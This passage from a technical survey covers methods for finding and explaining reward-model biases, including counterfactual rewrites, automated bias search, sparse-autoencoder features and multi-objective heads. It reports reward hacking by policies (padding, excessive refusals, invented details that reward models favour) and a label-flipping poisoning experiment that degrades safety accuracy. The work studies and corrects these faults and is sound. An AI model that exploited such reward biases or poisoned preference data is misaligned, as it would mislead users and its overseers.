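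Reber and colleagues then measured several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. The company NCSOFT had trained one of the models to correct biases in another, FsfairX, including its preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may also have started to penalise complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice, as RATE requires, cost about $60.

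### Total and direct effects

Making an answer longer usually adds detail, so the analyst has to decide whether to measure the total effect of length, which includes the effect of the added detail, or the direct effect, which excludes it.

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for each relevant fact and 0.2 points for each extra 100 words. Adding 100 words with no new information would raise the score by 0.2. But a rewriter told only to make the answer 100 words longer would usually add a fact too, raising the score by 2.2. Both results are correct, and the wording of the instruction determines whether the analyst measures the effect of length alone or of length and the added fact together. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a "more helpful" answer likewise changes different attributes than asking for one with additional relevant information.

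For length, RATE's prompt told GPT-4o to change nothing else, which should give something close to the direct effect. But lengthening a text always adds something. When GPT-4o lengthened a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives, it added explanations to the items. Shortening a text usually removes facts, and a model that lengthens it again has no access to them. For originally long answers, RATE may therefore compare two texts that both lack the original detail. This probably violates the assumption that lengthening and shortening have the same side effects.

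The finding that length has little effect therefore applies to length without much of the detail that usually comes with it. The total effect of length, including that added detail, could still be large. If so, a policy might give longer answers after training, as in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, even if the reward model gave little credit for padding.

Other researchers prefer broader definitions. *Text-Transport* (2023) estimates an attribute's "natural effect," which includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. Optimistic texts nearly always express positive emotion, for example, so the effect of optimism without positive emotion may be hard to interpret. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal rewrite as one that changes an attribute and lets its consequences follow, which corresponds to a total effect. A natural effect can be broader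 than a total effect because two attributes can occur together without either causing the other, as when a cheerful author produces both optimism and positive emotion. By contrast, *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) estimates the effect of one attribute with the rest of the text drawn from the same distribution in both conditions.

The direct effect of length seems better for finding faults in a reward model, because an answer deserves credit for extra facts but not for extra words. The total effect is more useful for predicting how the score will change if a policy starts writing longer answers that also contain more facts, as longer answers usually do. That prediction will fail if training teaches the policy to pad its answers.

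### Searching for biases

An analyst can only test attributes that someone has thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to propose them. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it. Their search works as follows:

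1. Choose a topic, such as requests for help with Python code, and have a language model write user prompts about it.
2. Collect answers from six open language models and score them with the reward model.
3. Show a language model the answers to each prompt with the scores reversed, and ask which features are more common among the low-scoring ones. These are really the high-scoring ones, and the reversal encourages it to look for flaws.
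4. Add each proposed feature to a sample of answers, then measure the effect on the reward model's score and on the judge's preference.
5. Keep the most promising features, ask for four variations of each, and repeat.

They studied Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, and ran the search on 20 topics, testing 320 features for each. To check the measurements, they first tested seven formatting features that earlier research had examined. On a broad set of prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only one of the seven, bold text, which roughly agrees with results for another reward model. It also favoured lists on requests for how-to guides.

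The search produced 17 candidate biases in seven of the topics. Wang and colleagues tested them on new prompts with three rewriters, and ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

Skywork-V2-8B often scores an answer higher when it has three spaces between words. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling mistakes as a feature. Spelling mistakes lowered the score by 0.40, and a variation with repeated words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge chose the spaced-out version only 3% of the time. The bias appeared in most, but not all, topics where users wanted ordinary conversational text.

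Invented evidence is a more serious problem. The search found that when users asked about plausible events that had never happened, the reward model favoured answers with a made-up quotation from a named official or agency. Wang and colleagues then added specific false details to the answers. This raised the score by 2.5 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge preferred the version with false details only 16% of the time. The reward model's bias therefore extended beyond the made-up quotations that the search had identified.

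To see what the search might miss, the researchers gave a reward model artificial biases for or against section headings, lists, and openings such as "Sure", and added random noise to its scores. The language model that proposes features could still name the right one when the noise was much larger than the bias. It did best when a feature was neither very rare nor nearly universal among the sampled answers. They repeated each condition only ten times and tested only the first round of proposals. The search has to find rare features, like triple spaces, through later variations. Searching in five rounds seemed to work better than testing 320 features at once, but they ran each version only once.

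The main search keeps the original answer as the version without the feature, so it relies on a single rewrite. Using three rewriters reduces the risk that one model's quirks explain the result, but it can't remove the effect of a quirk that all three share. Some original answers already had the feature. For one candidate feature, praising conspiracy theorists for their vigilance, 33% of the original answers already had it, so the measured effect probably understates the real one.

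Whether a preference counts as a bias also depends on who is judging. One of the 17 candidates was suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by their belief in a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider reasonable advice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead asks people to compare pairs of answers made with RATE's rewriting procedure. It reports how often the reward model favours the altered answer and how often it disagrees with the majority of people. Similar searches exist for language models that act as judges. *BiasScope* (2026), for example, looks for biases in a judge's explanations of its own mistakes.

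### Explanations that have to pass a test

Someone investigating a single surprising score needs to know why one answer beat another. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to suggest reasons, such as the better-scoring answer having clear labels. A reason passes their test only if adding the attribute to the lower-scoring answer raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score.

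Testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour guards against some rewriter artefacts. If a rewriter improves every text it touches, adding almost any behaviour will appear to raise the score, but removing it will often raise the score too, so the explanation will fail the removal test. In most of the comparisons He and colleagues report, explanations did pass the addition test more often than the removal test.

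They first trained the explainer to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o, then trained it to prefer reasons that had passed both tests over those that had not. They evaluated it on three reward models, with 300 new pairs of answers and three reasons per pair. The table gives the share of reasons that passed both tests. The ranges cover three versions of the explainer, built on different language models.

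| Reward model | Fixed list of attributes | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 43–45% |

If each edit moved the score up or down at random, 25% of reasons would pass. The trained explainer does clearly better, but more than half of its reasons still fail. The test is also lenient, since a change of any size in the right direction counts.

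He and colleagues report accuracy of 82% to 92% on a more flattering measure, compared with 75% to 79% for GPT-4o. A language model sees one reason and both answers, and picks the answer that fits the reason better. Accuracy is the share of cases in which it picks the higher-scoring answer. A reason can do well on this measure by describing a real difference between the answers that had no effect on the score, so the two-way test is better evidence about causes.

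To look for biases, He and colleagues examined pairs in which the reward model disagreed with people and kept the reasons that passed both tests. For RM-Mistral, they found six suspected biases in 50 pairs, including padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details back, and adding precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They then inserted such behaviours into answers that people had rejected and continued training the reward models on the resulting pairs, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary preference data. They trained control models on the same total amount of data, all of it ordinary preference data. The table shows percentage scores on two benchmarks of resistance to misleading features.

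| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

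On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. The targeted pairs made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, at least for the two older reward models. Skywork-V2-1.7B hardly changed on either benchmark. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, FsfairX gained 1.7 points, while RM-Mistral lost 1.3 and Skywork-V2-1.7B lost 0.4. The results suggest that the explainer found some real weaknesses in FsfairX and RM-Mistral, but they don't show that every suspected bias was real.

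### Why separate effects need not add up

It is tempting to test several attributes one at a time and treat the results as a breakdown of the score difference between two answers. One of He and colleagues' examples shows the problem. A user asked whether a MacBook has three legs or four. An answer explaining that it is a laptop and has no legs scored 3.6, and an answer saying that it typically has four legs scored −3.1. The explainer gave three reasons for the 6.7-point gap:

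| Behaviour | Added to the lower-scoring answer | Removed from the higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what the object is before answering | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Clarifies the context to avoid a misunderstanding | +5.6 | −0.3 |
| Describes the object's physical structure | +5.7 | −0.7 |
| Sum | +12.8 | −3.3 |

The score changes from the additions sum to almost twice the gap, and those from the removals sum to half of it, probably because the behaviours can substitute for one another. Any of these explanations might make up for most of the score lost to the claim about four legs, so whichever is added first raises the score a lot. Removing one from the better answer lowers the score less because the others remain.

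For example, suppose two behaviours are worth 3 points each on their own but only 4 points together. The effects of adding each one separately sum to 6, and the effects of removing each one separately from an answer that has both sum to 2. The Shapley values are 2 points each, which sum to 4. But calculating them requires a version of the answer for every combination of behaviours, and each version has its own unintended changes.

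Overlapping descriptions cause a similar problem. In another example, two answers about mixing red and blue paint differed by 1.1 points. Removing each of three behaviours separately from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score, and the drops added up to 6.3 points. Two of the behaviours, using concise wording instead of conversational filler and leaving out conversational padding, are almost the same, so the sum counts their shared effect twice. Removing either one also lowered the score by more than 1.1 points, so the lower-scoring answer must have had features that raised its own score. A list of reasons why the other answer won leaves these out.

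The separate effects add up to the score difference between the answers if the attributes don't interact, the rewriter changes each one without touching the others, and the list covers every difference between the answers. An analyst can test this by making all the listed changes at once and comparing the resulting change in score with the sum of the separate effects.

### Rewriter artefacts and attributes that cannot change alone

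Researchers mostly use other language models to check the quality of rewrites. In He and colleagues' study, two language-model judges gave the rewrites average scores above 9 out of 10, but one of the study's own examples changes more than it should. The rewriter was supposed to add an invitation for the user to specify what kind of wave a question was about. It replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with this invitation, and the reward score rose by 2.5 points. Some of that gain may have come from removing the irrelevant question. Reber and colleagues say that judging whether a rewrite is good enough is ultimately subjective, though they find it fairly easy to do by reading examples.

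A rewriter may also produce text that nobody would write. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". A reward model has probably seen little text like this in training, so its score may reflect the odd phrasing more than the sentiment. A second rewrite does not solve this if it is just as odd. Reber and colleagues avoid the problem by using only datasets in which the attribute makes sense for every response.

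For some attributes, no rewrite can change the attribute alone. Correcting a wrong answer to a maths problem may require a different argument, which changes the length, the structure and perhaps the difficulty of the text. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* explicitly requires that the attribute be able to take either value, whatever the rest of the text is like. A correct answer can't contain a false conclusion, so correctness fails this condition when the conclusion is part of the text being held fixed. The analyst can still measure the effect of replacing a wrong solution with a right one, but the result is the combined effect of several changes.

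A policy won't necessarily learn a behaviour just because it has a large effect on the score. If the reference policy almost never puts three spaces between words, training might never sample such an answer and so never reward it. Wang and colleagues accept that policies may never learn some of the biases they found for this reason, but think the biases are worth knowing about because it is hard to predict which ones policies will learn. A policy is more likely to learn to invent details than to use triple spaces, because language models already invent details.

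## Decomposing the score inside the network

Editing an answer can show that bold text raises its score, but not which parts of the network are responsible. An analyst with access to the weights can divide the score exactly among the parts of the network that feed into the last step, because in a typical reward model that step is a weighted sum. It is much harder to show that the resulting shares describe causes.

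### One number per component

A language model builds up its activations by addition. Each token starts as a list of numbers called an embedding. Every layer then adds two more lists. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. For the last token of an answer, the final list is

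h = embedding + attention 1 + MLP 1 + attention 2 + MLP 2 + …

Since the score is r = w·h + c, it divides in the same way:

r = w·embedding + w·(attention 1) + w·(MLP 1) + w·(attention 2) + w·(MLP 2) + … + c.

Each term is one number, the component's share of the score. A model with 32 layers has 65 such terms, plus the constant. For two answers to the same prompt, subtracting one answer's shares from the other's splits the score difference among the components, and the constant cancels. If the last MLP contributes 9 points to one answer and 4 to the other, it accounts for 5 points of the difference.

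Most models divide h by a measure of its overall size just before the scoring head. An answer's shares still add up to its score if the analyst divides them all by the same number, but that number differs between answers. Suppose the raw shares add up to 12 for one answer and 10 for another, and the network divides the first by 3 and the second by 2. The scores are then 4 and 5, so the answer with the larger raw sum gets the lower score.

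In *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models, Nadaf (2026) treats this rescaling as part of w, accepting a small inconsistency to keep the formula simple. He used the library on two 32-layer models, ArmoRM and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model older than the one Wang and colleagues searched for biases. In at least 192 of every 200 pairs of answers, the last MLP was among the ten components with the largest shares. ArmoRM has no single w, because it scores an answer on 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt. Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions, so for ArmoRM the shares break down only an approximation of the score.

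### Why a share can differ from an effect

A component's share is what it adds to the score directly. Its causal effect is how much the score would change if the component behaved differently, including through its influence on later components.

Suppose an early component detects a polite opening and adds 1 point to the score, and a later component responds to the early one's output by adding 4 points. Their shares are 1 and 4. But disabling the early component removes all 5 points, much more than its share, because the later component no longer has anything to respond to.

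Redundancy can make a component's share of the score larger than the effect of disabling it. Suppose an early component adds 4 points, and a later one would add the same 4 points only if the early one had not. The early component's share is 4, but disabling it leaves the score unchanged.

Shares also count only what a component adds at the last token. Much of an early layer's effect on the score comes from what it adds at other tokens. Later attention blocks carry that information to the last token, so the effect is counted in their shares.

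Activation patching instead measures each component's effect on the score. The analyst runs the reward model on the preferred answer, replaces one component's output with its output for the rejected answer, and records how much the score changes. Nadaf did this for all 64 attention blocks and MLPs, then calculated the rank correlation between the sizes of their shares and their patching effects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the components identically.

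| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair, the last MLP in the Skywork model had the largest share, at 5.60 points, but the late MLPs had patching effects close to zero. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.31 points. Nadaf explains the mismatch by arguing that other paths compensate for the loss of a late MLP, but nothing downstream can make up for the loss of an early layer.

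However, redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no component comes after it to compensate. If this MLP accounts for 5.60 of the difference between the answers, replacing its output at the last token with its output at the last token of the other answer should change w·h by exactly 5.60.

A more likely explanation is the way the library handles answers of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the rejected answer is shorter, the last token of the preferred answer keeps its original activations. Patching the last MLP then cannot affect the score, since its output for other tokens never reaches the scoring head. If the rejected answer is longer, the last token of the preferred answer receives activations from the middle of the rejected one.

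The patching effect of 30.31 also looks too large. Replacing one component lowered the score by nearly five times the average gap between preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness, which was only 6.4 points. The first MLP processes individual tokens, so copying its output by position combines the embedding of one word with the processing of another. The score may have dropped so far because the input no longer made sense.

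The samples are also very small. Patching every component takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for calculating the shares, and Nadaf patched only one pair per category in each model. The library's bias tests used one to three pairs each. Two pairs gave an effect size of −5.82 standard deviations for sycophancy, and a single pair gave an infinite one for repetition. Nadaf acknowledges these limits. His advice not to treat a share as a cause is sound and follows from the arithmetic alone. The negative correlations add little support for it until someone repeats the test on many pairs with properly aligned tokens.

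### Shares of features

Layers and blocks are hard to interpret because one MLP may respond to grammar, tone and correctness at once. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features that people can name. Each active feature adds its strength times w·d to the score, where d is the feature's direction. A hedging feature with strength 3 and w·d = −0.4 would lower the score by 1.2 points. Since w·d is the same for every answer, an analyst can rank all the features by their effect per unit of strength without running any text through the model. But each feature's share of the score depends on how the autoencoder happened to divide up the activations.

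Overlapping directions are one reason a feature's share of the score can depend on the other features in the dictionary. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the scoring head adds them to get 4. If the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), and the features' shares of the score are 3 and 1. If it contains (1, 0) and (1, 1) instead, the activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), and the shares are 2 and 2. Both dictionaries reproduce the activation perfectly with two features. The direction (1, 0) appears in both, but its share falls from 3 to 2 because the other feature changed.

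Overlap probably affects some of Nadaf's other results. He found directions for six concepts by comparing activations for contrasting texts, and all six pointed partly along w in the Skywork model. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet their cosine similarities with w were 0.26 and 0.25 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The two directions may share something that has nothing to do with either concept, such as a difference in fluency between the contrasting texts.

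Nadaf also added each direction to the Skywork model's activations and found that the score rose almost linearly. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine similarity. A linear scoring head would produce that pattern for any directions of equal length, whatever they represented, so the result doesn't show that the concepts themselves affect the score.

Text properties that occur together cause a different problem. An autoencoder is trained to use few features, so if bullet points nearly always come with padding, training favors one feature for the combination over two separate ones. That feature's share of the score then covers both, as in the earlier example where extra words always came with an extra fact. Someone who names the feature "bullet points" after reading a few examples will miss the padding.

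An autoencoder can also split one concept among several features. In an early experiment, researchers trained autoencoders on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model that had been trained on part of HH-RLHF. They used a fast approximation to pick the 300 most important of about 32,000 features in a layer, then removed those one at a time and rescored the text. The reward model scored answers much lower when they contained web addresses, and separate features responded to pieces such as "https" and ".com". These features had similar directions. Even with the five most important ones removed, an answer with a link scored lower than one without. Measuring the effect of only one of these features would have underestimated the penalty.

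In the same experiment, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a plain factual answer raised its score considerably, and removing four related features cancelled some of the gain. Features therefore let the researchers check a suspected quirk by changing the network as well as by editing the text. However, they studied only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, and an analyst might have found the same quirks by reading and editing high-scoring answers.

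The last problem is reconstruction error. An autoencoder learns to reproduce h, most of which may have nothing to do with the score. If h has a length of 100 and the reconstruction misses 1% of its squared length, the error has a length of 10. With 4,096 numbers in h and a w of length 1, that error would typically change the score by about 0.16 points if its direction were random, but by 10 points if it lay exactly along w. The shares may therefore not add up to the score even when the overall reconstruction is good, and the analyst should report the remainder. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) avoids the remainder by attaching the scoring head directly to the features.

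### Features that are more active in hacked answers

Researchers usually connect features with reward hacking by collecting hacked answers and looking for features that are unusually active in them. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song et al., 2025) did this for reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. One such model gave a score of 0.973 to a step making the contradictory claim that x is at least 5 and at most −5.

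Researchers trained autoencoders on reward models' activations from 190,000 reasoning steps. They labelled a step as hacked if it was wrong but had a high score, and as normal otherwise. For each feature, they calculated a t-statistic, the difference between its average activity in the two groups divided by the standard error of that difference. They kept features with a t-statistic above 4 or below −4.

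To correct the score, they replaced the feature's value with each value it takes across the dataset, rescored the step each time, and averaged the results:

adjusted score(x) = Σ P(Z = z) × score(x with the feature set to z),

where Z is the feature's value and the sum runs over all its possible values. In the final layer, where the score is linear, this simply replaces the feature's share with its average share. The feature then adds the same amount to every step and no longer affects their ranking. In an earlier layer, the rest of the network has to run again for each value, and the correction can differ from step to step.

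Song and colleagues call this a backdoor adjustment, a standard way of removing the influence of a common cause. They assume that stylistic habits affect both how people write a solution and how annotators label it. But the reward model computes the feature from the text, so the feature lies between the text and the score rather than causing both. Fixing it blocks one route from the text to the score, which is desirable only if that route carries nothing useful.

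Accuracy improved in all 12 combinations of two reward models, three policies and two datasets. The policies proposed steps, and a search procedure kept the partial solutions with the highest adjusted scores. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. However, these gains don't show that the selected features caused the hacking.

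The comparison with normal steps can select the wrong features. Suppose that 1,000 steps divide as follows:

| Steps | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong | 100 | 200 |

Only the 100 wrong steps with high scores count as hacked. A "clear notation" feature that is active in every high-scoring step and no others would be active in all the hacked steps but only 67% of the normal ones, which gives a t-statistic of about 21, so it would be selected. But it would also be active in 86% of correct steps and only 33% of wrong ones, so removing it would take away useful information.

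A "mistake" feature that is active in every wrong step would have an even larger t-statistic, about 56. This feature is common in hacked steps because they contain mistakes, and the reward model may well use it to lower their scores. If so, holding its value fixed would raise those scores further. A feature can therefore be far more active in hacked answers and still lower their scores.

Large samples make the threshold of 4 easy to pass. With 10,000 steps in each group, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations is enough. The t-statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, which is not directly connected to how much the feature affects the score.

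Length and completeness can mislead in the same way. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares features in 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. The high-reward texts were also longer. A feature that tracks only length, or whether the solution was finished, could therefore distinguish the two groups without measuring the quality of the reasoning.

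It would be better to compare hacked steps with wrong steps that got low scores. This would hold correctness fixed and could reveal why the reward model missed some mistakes and caught others. The comparison would not select the "mistake" feature, which is equally active in both groups. It would still select "clear notation", so an analyst would also need to know whether that feature accompanies good work elsewhere.

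The most direct test is to change the feature in hacked answers and see whether the score falls. Song and colleagues found that adjusting their selected features lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed the scores of normal steps. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect on either group. This is good evidence that the selected features, taken together, inflated the scores of hacked steps, but the effect is small for a score that runs from 0 to 1.

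Random features are also a weak control, because most features probably have little effect on any score. A stronger control would use equally active and influential features that were not associated with hacking. The normal group also includes both high-scoring and low-scoring steps, so its small average change could result from scores falling for good steps and rising for bad ones. Separate results for correct high-scoring steps would show whether their scores fell.

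The features may not be very distinct either. Song and colleagues show training curves for one layer, in which about 3,600 features were active at once. With that many, overlapping directions are hard to avoid, and adjusting one feature is unlikely to isolate one idea.

### Inferring the reward from a policy

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) considers an analyst who cannot access the reward model and can only sample from a policy before and after training. Under the formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies each response's probability by exp(score/β) and by a constant that depends only on the prompt. The analyst can therefore learn about the score from which responses became more likely.

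Their method trains a new network to tell the two policies apart. For each prompt it receives one response from the trained policy and four from the original, and learns to give the trained policy's response the highest score. The probability it assigns to response i is

exp(R_i) / (exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_5)),

where R is the score it gives each response. The prompt's constant is the same for all five responses and cancels. With two responses instead of five, this would be the Bradley–Terry formula.

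Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two sets of scores agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. The reconstruction describes whatever distinguishes the policies, which could include side effects of training that the original reward model never rewarded. It also can't separate features that always changed together.

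They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the final activations of the reconstructed reward model, with an extra penalty for reconstruction errors that change the score. To find hacking features, they averaged each feature's share over a set of known hacked responses and compared it with its usual share:

H = (average share in hacked responses − average share in general) / standard deviation of the share in general.

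Beigi and colleagues flagged a feature if it raised the score of hacked responses and its H was above 2. H uses a feature's share instead of its activity. That share is the feature's strength times a fixed weight, w·d, but the size of the weight cancels when the difference in shares is divided by the standard deviation, leaving only its sign. In effect, they flagged features that have a positive weight and are much more active than usual in hacked responses, regardless of how much those features matter to the score.

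The positive weight rules out the "mistake" feature from the earlier example, which lowers scores, but not features of good answers. Hacked responses have high scores by definition, so comparing them with responses in general will tend to flag anything that raises scores. Comparing them with good responses that score just as high would reduce this problem.

The last step divides the reconstructed reward in two:

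R = R_clean + R_hack,

where R_hack is the sum of the flagged shares and R_clean is the rest (the constant doesn't matter). The flagging test's indifference to size does less damage here, because a feature with a tiny weight adds little to either part.

Beigi and colleagues flagged 22 features for policies that had learned to write long answers and 19 for policies that refused too often. A language model described the 22 as verbosity, restatement, caveats and padding. The size of R_hack distinguished hacked responses from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the proxy reward.

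Training the policies further on a corrected reward gave these results. A second reward model served as the true reward in the first two columns.

| Reward used | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| R_clean only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| R_clean minus a multiple of R_hack | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

Neither correction reduced the rate of appropriate refusals to harmful requests, which stayed at about 91%. The flagged features evidently contain much of what the policies were exploiting. Repeating the training after removing equally influential but unflagged features would show how much of the improvement came from removing the flagged features in particular. The method needs about 100 to 500 hacked examples, so it suits a developer who already knows what the hack looks like.

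### Checking features through the training data

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested features by using them to choose which training examples to alter. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, then trained an autoencoder on activations from three quarters of the way through each network. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

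They looked for features that were more active in one side of the preference pairs than the other, using

s = (A_chosen − A_rejected) / (A_chosen + A_rejected + C),

where A is a feature's total activity in the chosen or rejected responses and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for relevance to safety. They kept the 32 with the highest rating. In a separate check of 500 random features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

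Next they scored each training pair by how strongly these features favoured the chosen response, adjusting for length. In a poisoning experiment, they reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. They compared this with reversing either random pairs or the pairs with the largest gap in reward score. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench after reversing 5% of the labels.

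| Pairs reversed | Safety (1B) | Chat (1B) | Safety (3B) | Chat (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Largest reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The features identified pairs that matter for safety and little else. Reversing the labels on 0.5% of the pairs, about 500, cut the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 83.1%.

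Shi and colleagues also tried removing the pairs with the lowest scores, assuming that many had bad labels. Removing 4% of the data raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Removing more data gave smaller gains. These improvements are small compared with the damage from poisoning, perhaps because the original models had little room to improve.

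Both experiments show that the features can identify influential training pairs. They provide less evidence about how the original reward model computes its scores, because Shi and colleagues chose features by their activity and never measured each one's effect on the score. A feature that responds to dangerous content could identify the right pairs to reverse even if the scoring head didn't use it. An ordinary text classifier trained to recognise unsafe answers might find many of the same pairs, and comparing it with the features would show whether the reward model's activations added anything.

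## Reward models trained to keep the sources apart

A finished score is hard to divide into its sources, partly because ordinary training does not push a network to keep them separate. Some developers therefore build the separation in from the start. Most of their designs produce a score that is a sum of parts. Others control which examples or which activations can affect the score. These designs change what the reward model learns, unlike corrections made after training.

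### Rated objectives and a gate

A preference label records which of two answers was preferred, but not by how much. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Their reward model, ArmoRM, learns the ratings themselves. It has 19 objectives from eight datasets, including helpfulness, honesty, verbosity, safety and code readability.

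Training has two stages. Wang, Xiong and colleagues started from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and froze it. They then fitted a linear layer that predicts each rating from the final activations by minimising the squared error. In the second stage, a small network called a gate reads the prompt and gives each objective a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety might get a large weight on a dangerous request and a small one on a maths problem. The score is

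R = Σ g_i × (r_i − λ_i × v),

where g_i is the weight of objective i, r_i is its predicted rating and v is the predicted verbosity. The correction λ_i is there because most of the objectives were highly correlated with verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose each λ_i so that the corrected objective had no rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback dataset. The gate learns from ordinary preference pairs.

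The gate's weights depend only on the prompt, so the difference between two answers' scores on the same prompt is exactly the sum of the objectives' contributions. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for truthfulness, and both objectives have a λ of 0.2. A longer answer is predicted to be 0.2 higher in helpfulness, 0.1 lower in truthfulness and 0.5 higher in verbosity than a shorter one. Helpfulness then contributes 0.7 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.07, and truthfulness contributes 0.3 × (−0.1 − 0.1) = −0.06, so the longer answer scores 0.01 higher. As percentages of that difference, the contributions would be 700% and −600%, so it is better to report them in points.

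On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat comparisons, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on easy ones. The original network stayed frozen, so the gains came entirely from a different way of reading its activations. They may not be due to the separate objectives, because ArmoRM also learned from ratings and preference pairs that the original may not have seen.

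Some of ArmoRM's objectives are nearly duplicates. For example, it has two for helpfulness, one based on human annotators' ratings and the other on GPT-4's. If the two always agreed, the gate could move weight from one to the other without changing any score, so the weight on either one alone would mean little.

### A head for length and a head for quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used only two parts and needed no ratings. Two linear heads read the same final activations, and their outputs add up to the full score:

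r = r_Q + r_L,

where r_Q is meant to measure quality and r_L length. Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the full score plus two penalties. The first is

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length),

which is lowest when the quality head is uncorrelated with length and the length head is perfectly correlated with it. The second penalises overlap between the two heads' weights. Both would be easy to satisfy if the quality head's weights shrank to zero, so the designers fixed their size. After training, they discarded the length head and trained policies on r_Q alone.

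They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant. Raters had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

| Measure | Standard reward model | Quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

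### The cost of enforced independence

If longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete, a quality score that is unrelated to length must leave out some real quality. The earlier example of a score equal to q + 0.5L, where quality and length have a correlation of 0.6, shows how much. Suppose raters' choices follow that formula. The length head has to be a multiple of L, and the quality head has to be uncorrelated with L. The only split that satisfies both conditions is

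r_L = 1.1L and r_Q = q − 0.6L.

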